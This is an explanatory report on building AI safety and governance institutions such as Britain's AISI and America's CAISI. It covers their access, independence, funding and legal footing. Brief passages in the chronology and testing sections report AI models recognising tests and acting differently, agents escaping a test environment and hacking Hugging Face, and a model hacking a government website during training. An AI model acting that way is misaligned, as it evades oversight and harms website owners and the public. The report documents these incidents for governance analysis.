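# Building the institutions for AI expertise and governance: government bodies, university centres, think tanks and public-private partnerships

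## The jobs to be done and the bodies that do them

Institutions for AI expertise and governance are organisations that study and test advanced artificial intelligence, train people to understand it and advise decision-makers on it. Some are part of governments or universities; others are charities, think tanks or private firms. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Many also work on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, which explains part of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive.

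### Five jobs

The work divides into research, testing, training, policy advice and bringing parties together to agree on standards.

Research covers the risks of AI and ways to reduce them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks and how well companies' safeguards prevent misuse. It also works on alignment (getting a system to behave as its makers intend) and control (keeping a system under human control even if it is somewhat misaligned). Institutions can also fund research by outside teams, and AISI offers more than £15 million in grants for this.

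Testing consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems, that give each model a score. In others, known as red-teaming, people attack a model to find its weak points. To find a danger before the public meets it, a tester needs pre-release access, which is a developer's permission to test a model before its release. Even with this access, a test that finds no faults doesn't show that there are none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that began with a mandate from world leaders, points out that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Improving the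 tests is therefore a large part of the job.

Training supplies the staff for these bodies. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. It says they bring experience from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, so other organisations did much of the work of training them. Ministries and parliaments also need graduates who may never run an evaluation but can read one and see what it leaves out.

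Policy advice turns findings into something a minister can act on. In November 2026, AISI's directors briefed the British prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. Some advisers, such as Bengio and colleagues, summarise evidence but make no policy recommendations. This helps to explain how over 30 countries and international organisations could nominate experts to the group's advisory panel.

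Standards are agreed ways of doing things, such as running a test so that two laboratories can compare results. They are of little use unless companies, governments and researchers all accept them, so someone has to bring these groups together. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish light-touch work on procedures that others may adopt, as in Japan and the United States, from the European Union's practice of setting standards that feed into regulation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes suit this work partly because they already cooperate across borders. Researchers can also convene themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what AI researchers from many countries agree needs study. It also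 acknowledges that most of the world has no part in the discussion, since an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

Regulation is separate from these five jobs. Legislatures and regulators set binding rules and impose fines. They depend on all five jobs but can leave most of that work to others.

### Seven kinds of body

A **government technical institute** employs scientists to test models and tell officials what they find. The best-known example is AISI, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, also began as an AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation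 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates advanced models and has a role in the administration's plans for testing them before deployment, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports. The EU's AI Office does similar technical work but is also a regulator.

A **research funder** is a public agency that pays other people to do research, usually after a competition among applicants. One example is the US National Science Foundation, which supports academic science across most fields. Funders rarely run laboratories, so they influence research through what they choose to fund.

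A **university centre** brings together academics and students who study a subject. It can do both research and training, and work on a question for longer than a minister's term. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is an example.

A **think tank** studies policy problems and puts proposals to those in power. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit think tank, works on AI. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from development in which AI systems build their own successors, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

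An **outside evaluator** is a company or non-profit that tests or audits AI models developed by others. For example, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

A **charitable foundation** gives away private money. It does not answer to voters and can fund work on a subject before governments take an interest in it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large funder of work on AI risk.

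A **partnership** is a standing arrangement to pursue a common project. In a public-private partnership, government and private bodies share the money, equipment, staff or decisions. A multi-stakeholder partnership also gives a formal role to universities, charities or other civil-society groups. Britain's new biosecurity initiative could become a public-private partnership. The government is paying for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million of credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

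These are types, and real organisations mix them. AISI tests models, gives grants and advises ministers.

### Why developers do not supply this alone

The companies that build frontier models employ many safety researchers and test their own products. Bengio and colleagues count 12 of these companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve. Anyone arguing for other institutions has to show that this work still leaves something undone.

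Economists would begin with public goods, which people can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can stop others from using. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company pays the full cost of making AI safer but captures only part of the benefit, so it has reason to spend too little and rely on what others spend.

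Suppose it costs £10 million to find out why a common safeguard fails, and the answer is worth £3 million to each of five developers and £20 million to everybody else, or £35 million in total. No developer acting alone will pay, because it would get back only £3 million and would do better if a rival paid and published the answer. The same is true of any project with these benefits that costs between £3 million and £35 million. A developer that kept the answer secret and sold a safer product might recover its money, but its four rivals would keep using the faulty safeguard.

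Within one country, a government can solve this free-rider problem by taxing everybody and paying for the research. This is harder between countries because, as AI Impacts (2016) observed, no world government exists to make states contribute, so states can free-ride just as companies do. Blomquist and colleagues add that a state with enough at stake may pay for the research by itself and let others benefit, which would partly solve the problem. They also see limits to the public-good framing. Talk of shared responsibility can obscure the leading developers' greater obligations, and some safety research also makes AI more capable, which is a reason not to share all of it freely.

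*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities publish. It drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, out of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Strauss and colleagues argue that effects on users and on society remain neglected. They warn that this leaves thin coverage of some dangers that the companies themselves rate highest, such as persuasion and misinformation, and keeps important safeguards inside separate corporate efforts. A count of papers cannot show what a company knows and keeps private, but it is still a sensible measure for the public-good argument, since an unpublished finding helps mainly its owner.

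The LessWrong essay *why ai safety should be for profit* takes the opposing view that safety should become a business, because lawsuits, fines and nervous investors move companies far more than ethics does. Its model is cybersecurity, where a large commercial industry grew up to prevent breaches once they became expensive. This argument seems right where the customer who buys protection would also suffer the loss, but it is much weaker where the harm would fall on strangers. Governments also still pay for cybersecurity, even with a thriving industry. Britain's Budget of October 2026 included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

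Money alone would not solve the problem, because a few companies hold most of what the work requires. They have the unreleased models and the records of how they were trained, and they employ much of the talent. They also own or rent vast amounts of compute, the processing power needed to train, run or test AI models. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which hardly any university or charity could match, but it still relies on agreements with developers to see a model before release. Bengio and colleagues note that better open models, which outsiders can download, may widen scientific access even as the cost of training frontier models rises.

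The companies also have a stake in the answer. A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model may have to hold the model back while its rivals sell theirs. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after one of them bypassed security safeguards, and said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI has since asked for common industry standards so that slower, more careful companies do not lose out. The same article reports Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but an outsider cannot tell from an announcement whether six weeks is enough. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating,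 before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concedes part of this. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes him as saying of dangers such as new biological threats that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own".

### How AGI risk differs from ordinary technology policy

Most technology policy deals with products that have a history. Officials who set rules for cars can look up how many people died on the roads last year and how seat belts changed that number. AGI has no such record, and experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are likely. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress slows between now and 2030, that it continues at its recent rate, or that it speeds up dramatically because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They say this uncertainty creates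 an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. AISI's directors faced the same dilemma in November, when they told Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, while saying that they "remain highly uncertain".

The subject also changes faster than institutions usually do. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By November AISI's directors judged that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in a matter of months. Models can easily become obsolete before a three-year grant to study them ends.

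AI developers hold much of the evidence that outside researchers need. A road-safety laboratory can buy a car and crash it, but an AI researcher who buys access to a released model still can't see the unreleased version, the results of the company's own tests or its log of near misses. Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work. The Singapore Consensus accordingly recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers, so that researchers have evidence to study.

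Banks, like AI companies, know things that their supervisors do not, and drug companies see their trial results before regulators do. But regulators in those fields have long had the power to demand the data. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, with only a few jurisdictions turning parts of it into law.

### A short chronology

Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic groups to study risks from advanced AI, in 2005. Cambridge followed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and Berkeley with its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Charities and universities sustained this work with little help from the state until November 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The participating governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier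 AI, and Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Japan set one up in February 2024, and governments agreed on an international network at a summit in Seoul that May. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) describes how the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages as they worked. In September it emerged that another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. On 22 October governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language on which much of the web runs. Two days later the British government announced its package of around £600 million, including £120 million more for AISI,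 as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement under which people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and bad actors are kept from using AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

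## Deciding which body should do which job

Burnham's proposal that independent experts check developers' work leaves open who those experts should be and who should employ them. The choice depends on six properties of a body: its access to models and secrets, its independence, its authority to get findings acted on, its speed, its ability to hire and its durability. Bodies that do well on some of these usually do badly on others, so whoever assigns a job has to know which properties are essential to it.

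### Six tests

Access is how much of a model a body can examine. Anyone with an account can run a black-box test, which looks only at what goes into a model and what comes out. A white-box test examines the model's inner workings, and only the developer of a closed model can permit one. Some tests produce dangerous knowledge, such as a working method of attack, so the testers may need security clearances. A body scores well if the law obliges developers to give it access, and badly if it relies on their goodwill.

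AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and a third party can interfere with that access. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the White House asked both developers to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had already missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States received, but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By mid-October, AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government,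 according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

An independent body is free from the influence of those who would gain or lose by its findings. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, point out that an auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be chosen again. Publicly funded bodies face pressures too. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

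Authority can come from law or from influence, and CAISI is short of both. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that no federal agency or developer is legally required to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration restricted Mythos and Fable, with little effect on the decision. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so its findings can quickly reach someone who can act on them.

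Speed matters because findings go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. Private firms can move staff to a new problem quickly. Governments often have to run a competition before bringing in outside help, although Stein and colleagues suggest settling terms with approved experts in advance. University teams that wait for grants tend to be slower still.

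A body's ability to hire depends on the work and equipment it can offer as well as on pay. How much technical skill it needs depends on its job. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists make up over 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices itself. Agencies that supervise private auditors can use more generalists. A ministry that can't compete for machine-learning researchers might therefore still be able to run a good supervisory agency.

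Durability is the chance that a body will still be doing its job after its founders, funders and ministers have gone. A statutory footing helps, because a law, and not only a minister's decision, then sets out the body's existence, duties or powers. CAISI's responsibilities have no such protection. Its main role changed little when the administration renamed it in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, so a new name need not do much harm. Losing a leader is more serious, and in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started.

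### Four rival answers

Stein and colleagues argue for building the skill inside the state. They compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and found that public bodies do more of the work when the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risk is uncertain, checking is costly and the information is sensitive. Public inspectors are heavily involved in aviation, for example, while private firms do most of the checking of radio devices. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities looks more like the aviation case, so they recommend that public bodies "become directly involved in safety critical" evaluations, especially those that look inside a model. They would leave simpler tests, and audits of a company's security and management, largely to private firms under public supervision. They acknowledge that their comparison describes how governments have divided such work and does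 not measure which division worked best.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can find enough people, since most struggle to build and keep expertise on the scale required. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen. But they argue that the number of deep tests stays manageable because only a few companies build frontier models, and that public concern makes it easier to build capacity. AISI's growth supports them on hiring. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. However, hiring more people would not prevent a government from silencing a skilled institute it had built.

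One reason to rely on universities is their independence. Stein and colleagues include academics among the "most independent auditors aligned with public interest", along with public bodies and civil society. A second reason is the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found in corporate research. Neither group proposes that universities run the whole system. Academics usually lack early access to models, compute and speed, but much useful work needs none of these. For example, Stein and colleagues suggest that researchers can develop a test on an open model and later transfer it to a closed one. Universities are therefore well suited to research and training, but poorly suited to testing a model that a company plans to release next week.

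In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an independent international organisation to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. They write that its "primary funding base should be philanthropic", arguing that donors can take a longer view than elected governments and have less reason to spare domestic companies from scrutiny. Its staff could do much of the monitoring without anyone's permission by studying conversations that users publish, public code and procurement records. They put the cost at about $50 million over the first two or three years.

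Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that such a body would have weaknesses. It could not compel cloud providers to hand over their logs, which may hold the most telling evidence. Its donors would answer to no electorate, could withdraw faster than a government changes, and would probably come mainly from the United States and Britain. Bollinger and colleagues say the body should cap each donor's share, raise money in several regions and work with government institutes that can reach closed data. A cap would reduce dependence on any one donor but would not make the body answerable to the public. The detection methods are also unproven, since there has been no confirmed case to test them on.

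The remaining answer is to let companies and private evaluators lead. Brundage and colleagues want auditing that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They argue that private auditors can specialise and adapt faster than governments, and that using them stops any one institution from holding too much power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligence. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have some interest in the answer. A lighter version already exists in the White House accord, in which companies agreed to voluntary standards and to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

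The collapses of Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts auditors had approved, are the obvious reasons for caution. Brundage and colleagues use them to show what can happen when an auditor earns most of its money from a few large clients, and frontier AI has only a few large developers to audit. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, new ways of paying auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. These remedies might well work, but public supervision would no longer be very light.

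Stein's and Brundage's groups both want private auditors and public oversight, and differ mainly over who should run the deepest tests. The state has the better claim while those tests remain secret, uncertain and hard to standardise. That could change, because in several industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies learned enough from doing the work themselves to write standard guidelines and pass more of the auditing to private firms.

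### Conflicts between the tests

Working closely with developers gives an institute more access but makes it less independent. An institute that gets models because developers trust it can examine what outsiders can't, but it risks losing that access if it publishes a harsh report. Bollinger and colleagues see the same danger when a monitor runs on compute supplied by a developer it is meant to assess. A legal right of access would ease the conflict, because the developer could no longer punish a critic by withholding its next model.

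More authority can also mean less independence. In October CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to two of the president's advisers. A White House official said that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The move may give CAISI's findings more influence, but it also makes its staff easier to overrule. Durability and speed also conflict, since a law that protects an institute from a hostile minister may tie its duties to risks that have since changed.

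These conflicts are a reason to divide the work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no organisation controls the whole chain from model to compute to use, and recommends several partly independent centres, "each with its own lever", that watch one another. But these bodies will compete for the same few specialists, and each may assume that another is watching a particular danger, so each job still needs a lead body.

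The table gives a suggested division of jobs for a country whose AI developers grant some access. Testing depends most on access and authority, research on independence and time, and training on attracting good teachers. Advice needs a route to decision-makers, and standards need a convenor whom companies and other governments will accept.

| Body | Research | Testing | Training | Policy advice | Standards |
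|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government technical institute | Does work that needs secret access | Leads on dangerous abilities and white-box tests | Takes secondees | Leads on confidential findings | Leads |
| Research funder | Pays | Pays for better methods | Pays for doctoral places | Little role | Pays for supporting research |
| University centre | Leads | Develops new methods | Leads | Explains the evidence | Supplies experts |
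| Think tank | Studies policy questions | Little role | Offers placements | Leads on public proposals | Comments on drafts |
| Outside evaluator | Improves its own methods | Leads on routine tests and company audits | Trains on the job | Reports what it finds | Tries drafts in practice |
| Charitable foundation | Pays for neglected subjects | Pays for independent monitoring | Pays for fellowships | Pays think tanks | Pays for poorer groups to take part |
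| Partnership | Shares compute and data | Shares facilities | Arranges exchanges | Little role | Brings the parties together |

### An illustrative example: £20 million and no frontier developer

A hypothetical mid-sized country has no frontier developer and £20 million a year to spend. According to Mint, AISI's annual budget is about £66 million and the American agency's is $10 million, so £20 million could pay for a serious institute but not one the size of AISI. The allocations and staff costs below are invented to show the reasoning.

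Suppose first that developers refuse pre-release access but a partner institute shares what it learns. Australia has an arrangement of this kind. Its institute and AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and to open the way for staff exchanges, according to Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The country could then spend its money as follows:

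- £8 million on a government institute, with 30 technical staff at £200,000 each including overheads, and £2 million of compute. They would test released models in the country's own languages and against its own infrastructure, and brief ministers.
- £7 million on university research and training.
- £3 million on contracts with outside evaluators.
- £2 million on staff exchanges, a think tank and monitoring from public sources.

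Without early access to models, a larger government laboratory would mostly repeat tests that outsiders can already run, so universities get almost as much funding as the institute.

Now suppose that developers do grant access. The institute could do work that no university could, so its share might rise to £14 million, with £9 million for 45 technical staff and £5 million for compute and secure facilities. Universities would get £4 million, and the other two items £1 million each. At a dozen people per threat, 45 staff could examine three threats at once, with nine people left for everything else. The country should therefore choose threats that its partner neglects. If the partner already tests whether every new model can help with cyberattacks, a second team doing the same would add little.

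The first plan also assumes that the partner keeps sharing. If it stopped, £20 million would not replace what the country had lost, and a joint institute with its neighbours would become more attractive. Three such countries would have £60 million between them, close to AISI's budget. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institute for Africa. It found no dedicated national institute there, and only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A joint institute could hire more specialists and might have more influence with developers. But it would probably act more slowly, because several governments would have to agree on what it tests, and each minister would have less reason to treat its advice as their own.

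## Winning and keeping government backing

A minister who treats an institute's advice as their own can protect the institute only while in office. AISI has already worked under three prime ministers, and CAISI under two presidents with very different views of AI. To outlast its first supporters, an institute needs a political sponsor, a budget line, a suitable place in government, a legal basis and a channel to decision-makers.

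### What each kind of backing protects against

A political sponsor is a minister, legislator or head of government who will argue for the institute in meetings its staff do not attend. Sponsors protect it from neglect and from other departments that want its money or dislike its findings. An institute needs several sponsors, preferably from more than one party, because any of them can lose office suddenly.

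A budget line is money the government sets aside for the institute by name. Without one, a department can shrink the institute quietly by spending more on something else. If the line runs for several years, a director can offer jobs that last beyond the next budget.

The institute's place in government determines whose priorities it shares and who can overrule it. A safety body in a ministry for growth may struggle whenever a test threatens to delay a product. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have this worry about CAISI because it is in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. They have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security resources, or to the departments of State or War. But each of these departments has its own interests, and a military one, for example, would probably focus more on weapons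 than on harm to consumers.

A legal basis stops a minister from abolishing the institute or changing its purpose by signature alone, but it does not guarantee money. The US Congress authorises spending in one law and usually provides the money in another, so an agency can be legally secure and have very little to spend.

A channel to decision-makers is a regular way of getting findings to the right person before a decision. It helps keep an institute from becoming irrelevant, which can happen even to one with good funding and excellent staff.

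### Britain and the United States since 2023

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Biden administration placed its own institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. Congress gave it much less, $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

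Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, gave AISI its present name in February 2025 to reflect a focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The Spending Review of June 2025 gave AISI £240 million as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which AISI then belonged, planned in its research budget to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy what about £57 million would have bought in the first of those four years. But AISI could plan as far as March 2030, while CAISI had to win its funding again every year.

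CAISI's position worsened in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without giving a reason. CAISI's public reports stopped in June, and by August members of Congress were asking for an explanation. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been serving as acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

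Control of CAISI was also shifting. Around April, according to a report relayed by CNA, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House became public. In November, two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CAISI still formally belongs to the Commerce Department.

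AISI lost its parent department when Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and immediately broke up DSIT, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports. A fact sheet, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. A press release from two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, assigns it to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The two descriptions are compatible because AISI now answers to the part of the Cabinet Office that works directly for the prime minister. At the end of November, the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter on AISI's website still placed AISI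 in DSIT.

Reorganisations take time and lose staff, even when they move an institute closer to power. Hogarth, who now chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity.

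AISI then lost its most direct link to the prime minister when Jade Leung, its technology chief and an adviser to Burnham, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course" when it announced that she would stay on as AISI's vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

The government's support nevertheless grew. In October it promised AISI another £120 million, half the size of the four-year settlement, although The Straits Times' account doesn't say over what period it would be spent. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), after AISI's directors sent Burnham their letter on 29 November, he had AISI publish it and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The directors had warned him that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI might appear only after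 the acceleration had begun. If they are right, an institute needs a channel to the prime minister before a crisis starts.

### Why the budget gap is both sixfold and eightfold

Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Most of the difference comes from whether they count a loan. CAISI has $10 million from Congress and a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer counts half of the loan, giving CAISI $15 million for 2026, but the Associated Press leaves it out.

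The comparison also depends on which year's British figure is used, because AISI's budget fell from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27. The table shows how many times larger AISI's budget is under each combination, at about $1.34 to the pound.

| AISI's annual budget | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (about $88 million) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £60 million (about $80 million) | 8.0 | 5.4 |

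The two published ratios match 5.9 and 8.0, so the outlets probably used different British figures as well. The loan belongs in an estimate of what CAISI can spend this year but not in an assessment of its political support, because a two-year loan doesn't commit Congress to anything afterwards.

Neither ratio seems to include AISI's extra £120 million. If the government spread that evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year, or about 13 times CAISI's regular budget.

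### Putting CAISI into law

The main attempt to establish CAISI in law is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST.

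Obernolte considers his own bill's figure too low. He proposed an amendment raising it to $100 million a year, more than AISI's regular budget, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. House rules also prevent such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million, according to Transformer. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague have included $100 million in a wider draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which would also have CAISI license private auditors. That draft would override many state AI laws, and most Democrats would not accept its terms.

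Few people in Washington openly oppose more money for CAISI. In July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Kratsios told the science committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reported that the committee's senior Democrat would have supported the $100 million amendment. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for CAISI. But this agreement had not changed CAISI's regular budget by November, which suggests that appropriations are a better measure of support than public statements.

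Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence and attract staff who want stability. This is probably true, but much depends on the wording. A law that only listed CAISI's duties would not have kept Burns in his job or kept CAISI's reports public. To do both, Congress would have to require publication by a fixed date, with a narrow exception for secrets, and set a term of office for the director with limited grounds for dismissal. The courts might not uphold such limits on the president's power to dismiss the director.

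### Britain's proposed regulator

AISI has no basis in statute either, and two parliamentary committees proposed AI legislation in the autumn of 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a single independent oversight body set up by law. The body would write codes of practice, demand transparency and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee pointed out that regulators have no power to test a model before release or to block it.

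In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe* (HC 689), which focuses more on frontier models. It identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal right of access to models and no duty to report incidents. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or ban a model's deployment and suspend services.

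There is a good case for keeping these jobs apart, because a developer's engineers will probably speak more freely to AISI's scientists if those scientists can't shut down their product. A regulator with a legal right of access could also help AISI by making developers provide models they won't share voluntarily. But unless the bill creating the regulator also established AISI in law, a future prime minister could still close AISI or turn it into something else, and the regulator would lose its main source of technical evidence.

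### The case against a statute

The most obvious drawback of legislation is rigidity. AISI changed its name and emphasis in 2025, and moved to the centre of government in 2026, without waiting for Parliament. A detailed statute might have delayed both changes. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, and Obernolte tried to remove the cap because nobody knows the right number. If Congress passed the bill with the cap and the $20 million in place, CAISI could spend years trying to lift limits that its own supporters consider arbitrary.

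A statute might also damage developers' goodwill towards an institute. A company that shares a model by choice may let testers talk to its engineers and try unfinished versions. If the law compelled it to share, its lawyers might hand over only what was required. Most leading developers are also American, so they could respond to a British statute by releasing their models later in Britain or asking Washington to object. But goodwill didn't get AISI access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and a legal right might not have either if the American government had told Anthropic to refuse.

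Legislation also exposes an institute to bargaining over other issues. CAISI has support in both parties, but the Great American AI Act tied CAISI's future to a dispute over state laws. Supporters would do better to put the institute in a separate bill, as H.R. 9363 does.

These objections seem to apply mostly to long, detailed statutes. A short statute could establish the institute, protect its right to publish and give it or a regulator access to models, while leaving test methods, staff numbers and the list of risks to people who can change them quickly. It would still be difficult to draft, because it must define which models the right of access covers, and that definition will become outdated.

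### Closeness to the head of government

Both institutes moved closer to their heads of government in 2026. Supporters of the American change say it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. They have a point, since CAISI's leaders were mostly outside the group that decided to restrict Anthropic's models. A White House official also blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and a shorter chain of command might improve that coordination.

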